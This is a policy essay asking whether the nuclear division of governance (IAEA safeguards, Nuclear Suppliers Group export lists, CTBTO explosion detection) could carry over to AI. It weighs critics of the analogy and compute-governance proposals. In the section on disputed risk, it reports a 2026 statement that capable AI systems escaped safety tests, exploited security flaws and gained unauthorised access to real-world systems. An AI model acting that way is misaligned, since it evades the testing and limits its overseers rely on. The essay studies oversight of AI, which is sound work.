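# Where the Nuclear Division of Governance by Function Fails to Fit AI

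## How nuclear governance is divided, and what makes a boundary natural

Nuclear governance is the set of treaties, agencies and national controls that states use to try to stop civil nuclear technology from leading to weapons or accidents. Several institutions share the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material and facilities for peaceful purposes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an association of exporting governments, agrees on which nuclear goods its participants should control and on what terms. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear explosions. Each of these jobs is a governance function, a distinct task in overseeing a technology. Giving different functions to different institutions is called functional division.

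Artificial intelligence has no comparable arrangement, and people who want one often start from the nuclear case. Wasil (2024) recounts in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that scholars and public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have looked to the IAEA as a possible model. Some proposals would have an AI agency monitor advanced chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium. But AI is largely software that people can copy, and private companies do most of the development. Whether the nuclear division of labour could carry over to AI depends on what makes it work, and much of that is physical.

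### The material chain

A nuclear explosive needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither can be mined in usable form. A state has to produce one or the other through a sequence of industrial steps, the material chain, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes plant by plant.

The chain starts with ore. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, which are isotopes, or variants of the same element with different atomic masses. Only uranium-235 readily sustains a chain reaction. Mines and ore-processing plants usually ship uranium as a crude oxide called yellowcake. Yellowcake would be easy to weigh, but the IAEA does no detailed accounting at this stage. It receives only general information, and only from states that have accepted an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens the agency's information and access. Under the European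 Union's version, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other European states, governments report the location, operating status and annual production capacity of their mines.

A conversion plant then makes uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when warmed, from uranium that will be enriched. It makes uranium dioxide or metal from uranium that will go straight into fuel. The material is now in what the IAEA calls bulk form, meaning loose gas, liquid or powder. Operators account for it by weighing it and analysing samples, and IAEA inspectors take their own measurements.

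Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Below 20% the product is low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could go into a weapon. At 20% and above it is high-enriched uranium, which the IAEA treats as direct-use material. Inspectors at an enrichment plant need to measure the weight of uranium going in and coming out, and the enrichment of each batch. The NSG is concerned with the same plant for a different reason, since few states can build one without buying equipment or knowledge abroad.

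The next step is fuel fabrication, in which a plant forms uranium into pellets, seals them in metal rods and groups the rods into assemblies. Accounting gets easier here because assemblies are separate objects. Inspectors can count them, check their identities and test them with radiation instruments without opening them.

Fuel assemblies stay intact inside a reactor, so inspectors there mostly count items and check seals and camera recordings. But some of the uranium-238 in the assemblies absorbs neutrons and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239, so a used assembly contains plutonium that was not there when it was fresh. A dishonest operator could also irradiate undeclared uranium in a declared reactor and then remove it. The IAEA therefore asks about a plant's design and operation as well as its stock of fuel.

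Some countries then reprocess used fuel, separating the plutonium and remaining uranium from the highly radioactive waste. This returns the material to bulk form, and some of it sticks to pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure. Reprocessing plants are also sensitive because separated plutonium is much easier to make into a weapon than plutonium still in used fuel.

The remaining steps are to turn the plutonium or high-enriched uranium into metal components, assemble a device and, if the state wants proof that the design works, explode it. *Scanning of Vehicles for Nuclear Materials* (Katz, 2014) shows that bomb quantities of these materials emit so little penetrating radiation that shielding can hide them from detectors outside. An explosion, by contrast, shakes the ground, and sensors on other continents can record it. The IAEA therefore has to get close to the material, while the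 CTBTO can work from a distance.

### What safeguards check

Safeguards are the IAEA's measures for checking that states do not use nuclear material and facilities for weapons. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), sets out the standard terms. A state that agrees to these terms accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. Non-nuclear-weapon states take on this obligation when they join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) do not have this obligation, but each has offered a list of civil facilities from which the IAEA may choose which to safeguard.

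Under the standard agreement, full safeguards procedures begin when nuclear material pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment leaves the plant or process stage that produced it, or when a state imports such material. Safeguards do not apply to material in mining or ore processing. A state that imports uranium in an earlier form, or exports it to a non-nuclear-weapon state, must only report its amount and composition to the IAEA, unless the purpose is non-nuclear.

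Safeguards end when the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed, diluted until it has no relevant nuclear use, or left in a state from which recovery is impracticable. If the material goes abroad, responsibility passes from the exporting state to the receiving state at a point the two governments must agree on. Safeguards also have a gap, because a state may withdraw material for a military use that its agreements do not forbid, such as fuel for naval reactors. The procedures apply again once the material returns to peaceful use.

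Between these two points the main tool is material accountancy, which means measuring the nuclear material that a site holds, receives and ships, and checking that the totals agree. Operators take the measurements and keep the records. A national authority collects the results and reports to the IAEA, normally within 30 days of the end of any month in which stocks change. IAEA inspectors then verify the reports with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved material between visits. Inspection effort increases with the danger of the material. Routine inspection of reactors and sealed stores is capped at an average of 50 inspector-days a year per site. For a plant handling larger amounts of plutonium, or of uranium enriched above 5%, the cap must be at least 450 inspector-days.

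The IAEA's safeguards operation is large but not enormous. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

The aim in the standard agreement is the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the IAEA cannot exclude the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. It includes an allowance for losses in processing, so it is not the same as a critical mass, the minimum that sustains a chain reaction. "Timely" depends on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal components if it had everything else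 ready. The IAEA's glossary gives these values:

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a pure compound; 1–3 months in used fuel |
| Uranium-233 (made from thorium) | 8 kg | As for plutonium |
| High-enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium enriched below 20%, including natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months |
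| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain roughly 70 kg of uranium-235, so the two ways of stating the natural-uranium threshold are nearly equivalent. The table gives the IAEA a common scale, which inspectors can use to compare a drum of powder in one country with a pond of used fuel in another and to justify visiting one more often.

Accountancy of this kind checks whether a state's declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. An inspector can weigh every drum in a declared store and learn nothing about a plant that the government never mentioned. In the early 1990s it emerged that some states with full safeguards agreements had undeclared material and activities, and the IAEA responded with a programme that led to the model additional protocol of 1997. The agency now looks at a state as a whole, using satellite images, environmental samples,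 trade information and visits to places beyond the declared plants.

Completeness remains harder to establish. In its results for 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 still had an old form of agreement for states with little nuclear material, which gives the IAEA too little power to draw a conclusion. Not all of the 175 conclusions cover completeness. The IAEA concludes that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities only if the state has both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, and the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

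Even correctness depends on access, because inspectors who are able to weigh uranium still have to reach it. According to a European Union statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, Iran held 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% in June 2025. If all of it was at 60%, that is about ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month, and the IAEA afterwards lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where previously declared material is. It could draw no conclusion for 2025 about that material at several facilities. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reports that inspectors had still not returned to the affected sites a year after the attacks. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in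 November 2026 Iran was also refusing to let the agency inspect an enrichment plant or see its design plans.

### Export lists

Export control governs transfers. The participating governments of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on guidelines and lists of controlled items, and each then decides through its own licensing system whether a company may ship a given item to a given customer. The group itself has no inspectors and issues no licences. The IAEA publishes the guidelines at the governments' request but is not a member of the group.

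Part 1 of the guidelines contains what diplomats call a trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers IAEA safeguards. The list covers nuclear material, reactors, plants such as those for reprocessing, equipment specially designed for them, and related technology. It closely follows the material chain, as does the older list of the Zangger Committee, another group of supplier states. The Zangger list has successive headings for reactors, materials for reactors, reprocessing plants, and fuel fabrication.

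The Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines add conditions for the most sensitive steps, enrichment and reprocessing. Suppliers should not authorise transfers of plants, equipment or technology for these steps unless the receiving state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and fully complies with it. They also should not authorise a transfer while the IAEA's board is considering an agency report that finds the state in breach of its safeguards agreement. A national licensing official therefore relies on the findings of IAEA inspectors but does not need their files.

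Part 2 departs from the chain by covering dual-use items. These are equipment, materials, software and technology that have ordinary industrial uses but could also make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive or to nuclear work outside safeguards. Some precision machine tools are dual-use items, though a car-parts maker may have innocent reasons to buy one and never use it near nuclear material. An official cannot tell from the tool alone whether it is a proliferation risk. That depends on who is buying it, what else they have bought, and whether the use stated on the application makes sense.

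### Detecting explosions from a distance

The CTBTO watches for one kind of event, a nuclear explosion, wherever it happens. Its stations use four technologies, none of which requires entering a nuclear facility.

Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground. An underground explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. Analysts compare arrival times at several stations to find where and when the event happened, and use the strength and pattern of the waves to judge its size and whether it looks like an explosion. Hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans. Sound travels efficiently through a particular layer of seawater, so a small number of underwater microphones can cover whole ocean basins. Seismometers on some islands also pick up this sound when it reaches the shore.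 Infrasound stations measure tiny changes in air pressure at frequencies too low for people to hear, and are most useful for detecting explosions in the atmosphere.

With all three methods, a large chemical explosion can look much like a small nuclear one. Radionuclide stations help tell them apart by drawing air through filters and testing the dust for radioactive particles that fission produces. Some also test the air for radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test site when solid particles stay trapped. Scientists then run weather models backwards to estimate where the air came from and compare the answer with the seismic location. If the two agree, the evidence is strong. But a very small test, or one from which no gas escapes, can still leave doubt.

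The CTBTO sends the data and its own analysis to member states, which make the final judgement about what happened. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but only once it has entered into force, which it has not. The sensors can operate anyway because they sit outside the places under suspicion, on the territory of states that agreed to host them.

Working this way limits what the CTBTO can see. It learns nothing about stockpiles, centrifuge halls or untested weapon designs. It covers only testing, at the very end of the chain, and leaves the rest to others.

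### Where the institutions do not follow the chain

The division described so far gives material to one body, trade to another and explosions to a third, but the IAEA also does work that is not a step in producing plutonium. Besides verification, it promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, sets safety standards, helps states protect material against theft and sabotage, and coordinates the response to accidents. IAEA (2025) reports on mammography units the agency had delivered in Latin America and a food programme with 23 participating countries.

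These functions often apply to the same facility. A power reactor is subject to safeguards because of its fuel, to safety rules because it could release radiation, and to security measures because someone might attack it. In a June 2026 statement to the agency's board, the Director General of the IAEA (2026) discussed both the war's damage to safeguards in Iran and a drone strike that had forced the Barakah power plant in the United Arab Emirates onto backup diesel generators. Governments gave the IAEA international safety work as well, but nothing about a reactor required this, and a separate agency could do it.

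Some of the connections are written into the IAEA's rules. When a state receives a nuclear project from or through the agency, it must accept safeguards on that project, so promotion creates work for verification. Export control also supports safeguards. States with an additional protocol report exports of certain non-nuclear goods that are useful for making nuclear material. For example, they report exports of reactor-grade graphite that exceed 30 tonnes to any one country in a year. The IAEA can use these reports to look for activity that a buyer has not declared.

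More than one institution accounts for nuclear material. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, runs its own checks in its member states, and Argentina and Brazil have a joint accounting agency. The IAEA works alongside both. Enforcement is largely left to other bodies. As Wasil explains, the IAEA can inspect, evaluate evidence and report a state to the United Nations Security Council, but the Council and individual governments decide on sanctions.

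Even the vocabulary of nuclear governance does not divide cleanly by function. The joint glossary of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (P5, 2022) has separate chapters on nuclear testing, the production of nuclear material, non-proliferation, and safety and security. The states also added a new chapter on verification, monitoring and inspection, a subject that belongs to several of the others.

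### AI development in brief

AI development also follows a sequence, but much less of it is physical. Companies install specialised chips in data centres to obtain compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. During training, which some writers compare with enrichment, software on those chips repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well. These numbers, called the model weights, can be stored in a file. Unlike uranium, the file can be copied, and copying it leaves the original intact. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

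Model evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Deployment means putting the model into service, inside or outside the company that made it, and deployment monitoring means watching how people use it and what harm follows. Compute accounting, at the other end of the sequence, would mean recording who holds AI chips and checking that the chips are used as declared. Parts of such a system already exist. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) lists pre-deployment evaluation by the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and voluntary commitments by leading developers among the arrangements in operation.

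### The boundary test

A boundary between two governance functions is natural, in a useful sense of the word, when the thing under oversight marks it out and negotiators only have to recognise it. Other boundaries exist because governments found them convenient. The boundary test is a way of telling how far a function can stand on its own in an institution of its own. It consists of four questions:

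- Object: is there something that people can identify and count?
- Holder: does a particular person, organisation or site answer for it?
- Outside check: can an outsider check a measurement or a signal?
- Confidentiality: can a body do the job without another body's confidential information?

This test is a way to compare the nuclear functions with possible AI ones, and no treaty or agency prescribes it. The answers are matters of degree. Where the answer is "no", a function can still have a separate institution, but that institution will need agreements to supply what the object does not, such as rights of access or a requirement that someone keep records.

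Explosion detection does best. Its object is an event with a time, a place and a size. Outsiders can check it without anyone's permission because universities and governments have their own seismometers, and the CTBTO does not need the IAEA's inspection files or an exporter's licence records to do its job. However, the event has no declared holder, since no state registers a secret test in advance. The location usually indicates who was responsible, because a test under a country's territory points to that country, but an explosion over the open ocean would leave responsibility unsettled.

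In material accountancy, it is clearest what is being governed and who is responsible. Nuclear material has a measurable weight and isotopic composition, each plant has an operator, and the state is responsible for both. The rules also specify when responsibility passes from one country to another. Outside inspectors can check declared sites well, but only to the extent that they have access, as Iran shows. Completeness, meaning that a state has declared everything it should, is harder to verify because no single measurement can establish that a hidden plant does not exist.

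IAEA inspectors see commercial secrets, so the IAEA's standard agreement includes provisions to protect them. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must protect what it learns. It must be willing to examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises. A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without needing every detail of what happens inside. But these secrets belong to the operator and the state under inspection. What matters for the test is that the IAEA does not depend on secrets held by the NSG or the CTBTO. It also helps that an inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb.

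Export control is the least self-contained of the three. A shipment of centrifuge parts is easy enough to identify, the exporter who applies for a licence is an obvious holder, and customs officers can inspect the goods. With dual-use goods, however, an outsider can confirm what the item is and still not know what the buyer will do with it. To judge that, governments rely on intelligence and on each other's experience. Participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, notify each other when they refuse a sale. A licensing office without that information would make worse decisions, so the answer to the confidentiality question is at best a partial yes. The lists also cover software and technology, which can leave the country without passing through customs, as when an engineer emails a design file abroad.

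## The view that nuclear divisions have no counterpart in AI

Much of what a government might want to control in AI is software, which export officials already find hard to stop at a border. Some writers conclude from this and other differences that nuclear institutions are the wrong model for AI.

Afina and Lewis (2023), of the British policy institute Chatham House, responded to calls for an AI agency like the IAEA in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*. Kahn and Horowitz made a longer case against the nuclear model in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, doubted in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that anyone could verify limits on AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, rejected parts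 of the nuclear comparison but kept others.

These critics are usually discussing an “IAEA for AI” as a whole rather than the division of functions, so the implications of their arguments for that division are not obvious. Some of the arguments would count against any international AI agency, however many functions it had.

### Copying

Afina and Lewis argue that nuclear controls work because nobody can build a bomb without special material, and because inspectors can detect secret work from tiny traces of that material. They call AI “essentially software-based” and say it would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially as more developers release their models openly. They conclude that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI.

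Kahn and Horowitz make the same argument in terms of excludability, or how far access to a resource can be restricted. They consider compute the nearest thing AI has to plutonium. Restricting access to it looks feasible because NVIDIA dominates chip design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of NVIDIA chips into China despite export controls, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equivalents. Better algorithms also get more performance out of the same hardware. And if freely available models are good enough for most business and military purposes, states will have less reason to stockpile the best chips.

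Material accountancy shows the difficulty most clearly. When a plant ships 5 kg of plutonium, its own stock falls by 5 kg and the receiver's stock rises by the same amount, so an unrecorded shipment leaves a discrepancy in the accounts. If an employee secretly copies a file of model weights, the company still has the file, and an inventory would still balance. The copy has no registered operator and leaves no dust for an inspector to collect. For trained models, the copying argument therefore counts against three of the conditions in the boundary test: a countable object, a known holder and an outside check.

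The view has less force before training is finished. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) also think the differences between the technologies outweigh the similarities, but they accept that an advanced AI model, like a bomb, needs finite physical inputs. They write that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's compute. The AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield also bases a reply on the fact that training is physical. Klyman and Piliero, however, consider it nearly impossible to stop a model from spreading once it exists.

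Copying also matters much less for model evaluation. Identical copies behave alike under the same conditions, so the results of testing one apply to every copy that has not been altered.

The critics also make nuclear governance sound tidier than it is. Inspectors can find traces only where governments let them in, and Afina and Lewis themselves name Iraq in the late 1980s as a failure of safeguards. Kahn and Horowitz call the nuclear regime “essentially an export cartel”, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get without them. That description fits the Nuclear Suppliers Group better than the IAEA, whose safeguards also cover uranium that a state has produced for itself. If controls on chip exports failed, inspectors might still be able to account for chips in countries that had agreed to let them.

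### General purpose

Klyman and Piliero argue that AI lacks the hard lines between peaceful and military use that nuclear technology has. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so inspectors know which activities to worry about. But an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and one that writes marketing emails could write disinformation, with no separate mode for the harmful use.

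Kahn and Horowitz add that AI is useful across far more of the economy than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important use of fission in international politics is still the bomb. They acknowledge the worry that AI could help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, but argue that having more physics PhDs would also make such weapons easier for a country to acquire, and governments do not regulate degrees as they regulate weapons.

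This argument mostly concerns the outside check. An outsider might identify a model with certainty and still not know whether its users will do harm. Nuclear export officials have the same problem with precision machine tools. The argument also concerns the object of oversight, because AI development may have no step like reprocessing, where inspectors know to look harder.

The usual reply is that enrichment is dual-use too. Centrifuges that make fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb, and uranium does not change abruptly at the IAEA's 20% enrichment line. Some countries reprocess fuel in their civil programmes under safeguards, although Klyman and Piliero say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose.

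Their main example suggests that people drew many of the hard lines by agreement. They describe nuclear energy arrangements between the United States and nearly 50 countries, under which the partners receive fuel for light-water reactors (which use ordinary water) and agree not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors. The partners' peaceful status depends partly on that promise, because the physics of uranium would not stop them from building an enrichment plant.

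Inspection has a similar history. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban would have required some on-site inspections. The Soviet Union had offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, not the results of a technical calculation.

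This reply weakens the argument but does not refute it. Governments could bargain over enrichment because both sides could measure a percentage, but they have no agreed scale for how dangerous an AI model is. Participants at a February 2026 roundtable, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), called models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes general certification difficult. Negotiators could still choose a limit for AI, but they would first have to agree on what to measure, and current tests may not measure it well.

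### Strategic value by degrees

Kahn and Horowitz also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that this matters more than how good the weapons are. Even an old, crude bomb changes how other governments treat its owner. They point to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's enrichment sites in 2025 as a sign of how seriously other states take this. They think AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine. Its value to a state depends on how well it performs, and a slightly worse model is still useful.

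If this view is right, an AI inspectorate would have trouble deciding what matters. Nuclear inspectors can compare missing plutonium with a significant quantity, but there is no such figure for missing AI chips. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable that physics largely settles the nuclear amounts in advance. How dangerous an AI model is depends on data, training methods and design as well as compute.

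The CTBTO's job might have no counterpart in AI, because it depends on an event that sensors can detect. Panda suggests that AI may never have a “Hiroshima moment” and may instead spread gradually, as electricity and aviation did.

Nuclear signals have been less clear than this contrast implies. Panda recalls that American aircraft collected radioactive particles after the first Soviet test in 1949, but that analysts disagreed about whether a weapon had produced them. President Truman seems to have doubted that the Soviet Union had a bomb even well after that year.

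The argument is also weaker against accounting than it first appears. IAEA inspectors measure kilograms of nuclear material and its percentage enrichment, not whether a state is a nuclear power. Those quantities rise by degrees, and governments have decided at which points to act. Gradual change is mainly a reason to evaluate AI models often, since results for last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's.

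Kahn and Horowitz allow one exception, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It might give its creator a lasting advantage and so divide states as sharply as the bomb did. They consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. But if superintelligence did give such an advantage, AI would resemble nuclear weapons more closely and an agreement would probably be harder to reach. Daley examines a possible deal in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs to each other. The deal is plausible only if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to turn into a lasting monopoly, because a government that expected to win outright would have little reason to let its rival watch its progress.

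### Disputed risk

Governments had seen what nuclear weapons do before they built institutions to control them. Afina and Lewis argue that the fear of nuclear war was a main reason for founding the IAEA in 1957 and for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Writing in 2023, they saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential or catastrophic risk, and they thought talk of hypothetical disasters was drawing attention away from documented harms, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. Kahn and Horowitz likewise argue that the use of the bomb created the global consensus behind the nuclear regime. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, also objects that equating AI threats with nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

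This counts against AI institutions only if states will refuse intrusive oversight unless they agree on the danger.

Both the evidence and the politics have changed since 2023. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports a joint statement in September 2026 by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. According to the statement, capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The signatories want mandatory testing before release. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) reports an appeal made three weeks later.

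The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the September statement, so some of the countries whose cooperation would matter most have not endorsed this plan. Not signing does not prove that a government doubts the danger, and the British prime minister said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement himself. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable still described the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons as certain and those of AI as uncertain and changing.

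Disagreement about risk has little to do with the boundary test. An evaluator can find out whether a model helps with cyberattacks even if governments disagree about how bad such attacks could be. The disagreement does affect whether governments will fund the evaluator and make developers cooperate. Even a shared fear of nuclear war did not settle such questions quickly. The 1963 talks produced only a partial test ban, which left out underground tests, the kind that would have required on-site inspections.

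### Release and verification

Gibbons notes that a nuclear weapon kills people directly, when someone with authority uses it, whereas the head of an AI company may harm nobody by releasing a powerful model. The harm comes later, if other people use the model to attack infrastructure, develop biological weapons or spread false information. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay in which Panda and Christopher David LaRoche find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing such a capability to the public.

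This affects who is responsible when AI is misused. The developer, a company that builds a product on the model, and the person who misuses it may all share the blame, and no rule like the one for uranium shipments divides it among them.

But Gibbons finds one part of the nuclear comparison useful. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company may also make a very consequential decision alone. People have worried about leaving so much to one person in both cases. It is therefore clear who decides to release a model, even if many people decide how it is used later. This is a reason to put some oversight before release.

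Kozyulin objected to calls for a comprehensive ban on the grounds that verifying compliance was technically “practically impossible”. He cited the secrecy of advanced projects, the number of users, the technology's dual-use nature, the speed at which it spreads and the many systems it can be built into.

The reasons in this short comment do not apply equally to banning the use of AI and inspecting the companies that develop it. A large number of users would make a ban hard to enforce, but it matters much less for inspecting the few companies that can train frontier models. Secrecy is a problem in both cases.

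Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue the opposite, that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, also dispute the emphasis on technology. They accept that technical limits have held back nuclear verification, but think politics has been the main obstacle and expect the same for AI.

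Panda and McKeon also point out that people who borrow from nuclear verification often confuse IAEA safeguards with arms control verification. Arms control verification checks whether states are keeping their promises to one another, sometimes through very intrusive inspections and sometimes only with remote sensors. Even if the IAEA's methods would fail for AI, other kinds of verification might work.

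### One agency or several

Most of these arguments do not depend on how many institutions there are. A single AI agency would find it just as hard as a specialised accounting body to count copies of a model, and would have no better idea of how many missing chips should cause alarm. If oversight is impossible because no line separates peaceful from dangerous AI, combining the overseers will not help. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. That is as much a reason to delay one international body as to delay several, and it leaves open how a government should divide the work domestically.

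The critics often recommend several institutions. Afina and Lewis suggest staged releases with audits and risk assessments, on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and they see useful lessons in an EU reference laboratory for genetically modified food. Internationally, they would accept an agency inspired by the UN's climate science panel, or an expansion of an existing body such as the International Telecommunication Union, which sets standards and rules for communications. Approving products, testing them, assessing the science and setting standards are different governance functions. So although Afina and Lewis reject the nuclear set of functions, their proposals are compatible with dividing the work differently.

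Klyman and Piliero come closer to endorsing a split. They suggest that one agency might authorise AI laboratories and another might shut them down. They also want governments that cannot limit the technology to limit behaviour instead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in an agreement on incidents at sea. That agreement requires advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero think a similar rule could cover large training runs or dangerous AI incidents.

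Kahn and Horowitz prefer to work through existing institutions, such as the FDA for medicine and the International Civil Aviation Organization for aircraft. This divides governance by sector rather than by function. The FDA performs several functions in one field, including approving medicines and watching for harm after they go on sale, while the CTBTO performs one function everywhere. A sector regulator makes good sense for a product that uses AI in one field, since it already has expertise in that field. But a general-purpose model falls under many sectors at once, so a health regulator and a banking regulator might both have to examine the same model, or rely on someone else's tests.

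If anything, uncertainty about risk favours separate, modest bodies. A government that would refuse intrusive inspections might still join a scientific panel or share incident reports. The participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable doubted that anyone could recreate the nuclear regime for AI and preferred small agreements that could grow over time.

Secrecy is the most direct argument against splitting governance by function, though these critics do not develop it as one. An AI evaluator, a monitor of deployed models and a compute inspector might all need confidential information from the same developer, unlike the IAEA and the CTBTO, and each additional body with access could leak it. Daley explains that measures which give one side more assurance can also expose more of the other side's strategic secrets. In his hypothetical US–Chinese agreement, a single, jointly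 run technical secretariat receives records of chip use, compares them with chip inventories and asks for access when something looks wrong. The September 2026 statement also describes one possible body, which would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

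## The view that chips supply a material chain for AI

Some of the critics accept that AI development depends on finite physical inputs until a model exists. Supporters of compute governance, which means overseeing AI through the chips it runs on, base their case on this stage of development. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that four properties make chips easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a supplier can refuse to provide them. People can measure and report their processing power. A few companies dominate several steps of chip production.

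If chips supply a material chain for AI, governance functions could attach to its stages, as they do in nuclear governance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt very large training runs. It proposes controls at the points where chips are made, distributed and used. A registry would track chips from the factory, export controls would cover sales abroad, and auditors would check the supply chain and records of use.

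### From ore to a trained model

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the production of enriched uranium with the production of AI models. Mining and processing turn ore into yellowcake, which enrichment turns into low- or high-enriched uranium. Similarly, fabrication turns raw materials into chips, and training uses the chips to produce a model, which may fall below or above some level of capability. Chips correspond to yellowcake, training to enrichment, and a highly capable model to high-enriched uranium. Each process is slow, difficult and expensive, and outsiders might be able to monitor it.

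Sastry and colleagues conclude in a footnote that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and that a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. An enrichment plant changes the uranium that passes through it, whereas chips stay in place while data passes through them.

A chip registry could balance like nuclear material accounts when chips change hands, since a company that sells a chip no longer has it. But nothing has to balance between the chips in a data centre and the models trained there, so using the registry to monitor training would be more like counting centrifuges than accounting for uranium. An inspector who counted every centrifuge in a plant would know roughly how much uranium it could enrich in a month, but not how much it had enriched or to what level. Someone who counted chips would likewise know how large a model the owner could train, but not what the owner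 had trained.

Nuclear inspectors fill this gap by measuring the uranium. AI inspectors would need evidence of how the chips had been used, which is harder to get than a count. As equipment, chips are more like the enrichment machinery on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists than the material in the IAEA's accounts. They still do well on two questions of the boundary test, because they can be counted and have owners.

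Sastry and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the comparison. Chips emit no radiation, so they are harder to detect at ports, and inspectors could not use the methods that rely on the radioactivity of uranium and plutonium. The disadvantage at ports may be small, since shielded nuclear material is also hard to detect. It is greater inside a facility, where a nuclear inspector can test a sealed fuel assembly from outside, while a chip carries no such physical record of what it has computed. Enriched uranium also has fewer uses than a capable model, so an inspector can infer more from it about what its owner might intend. Anyone who obtains released model weights can skip the expensive training stage, and Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to this shortcut.

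### How few companies make the chips

Sastry and colleagues think chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the same comparison and says many steps have one to three companies.

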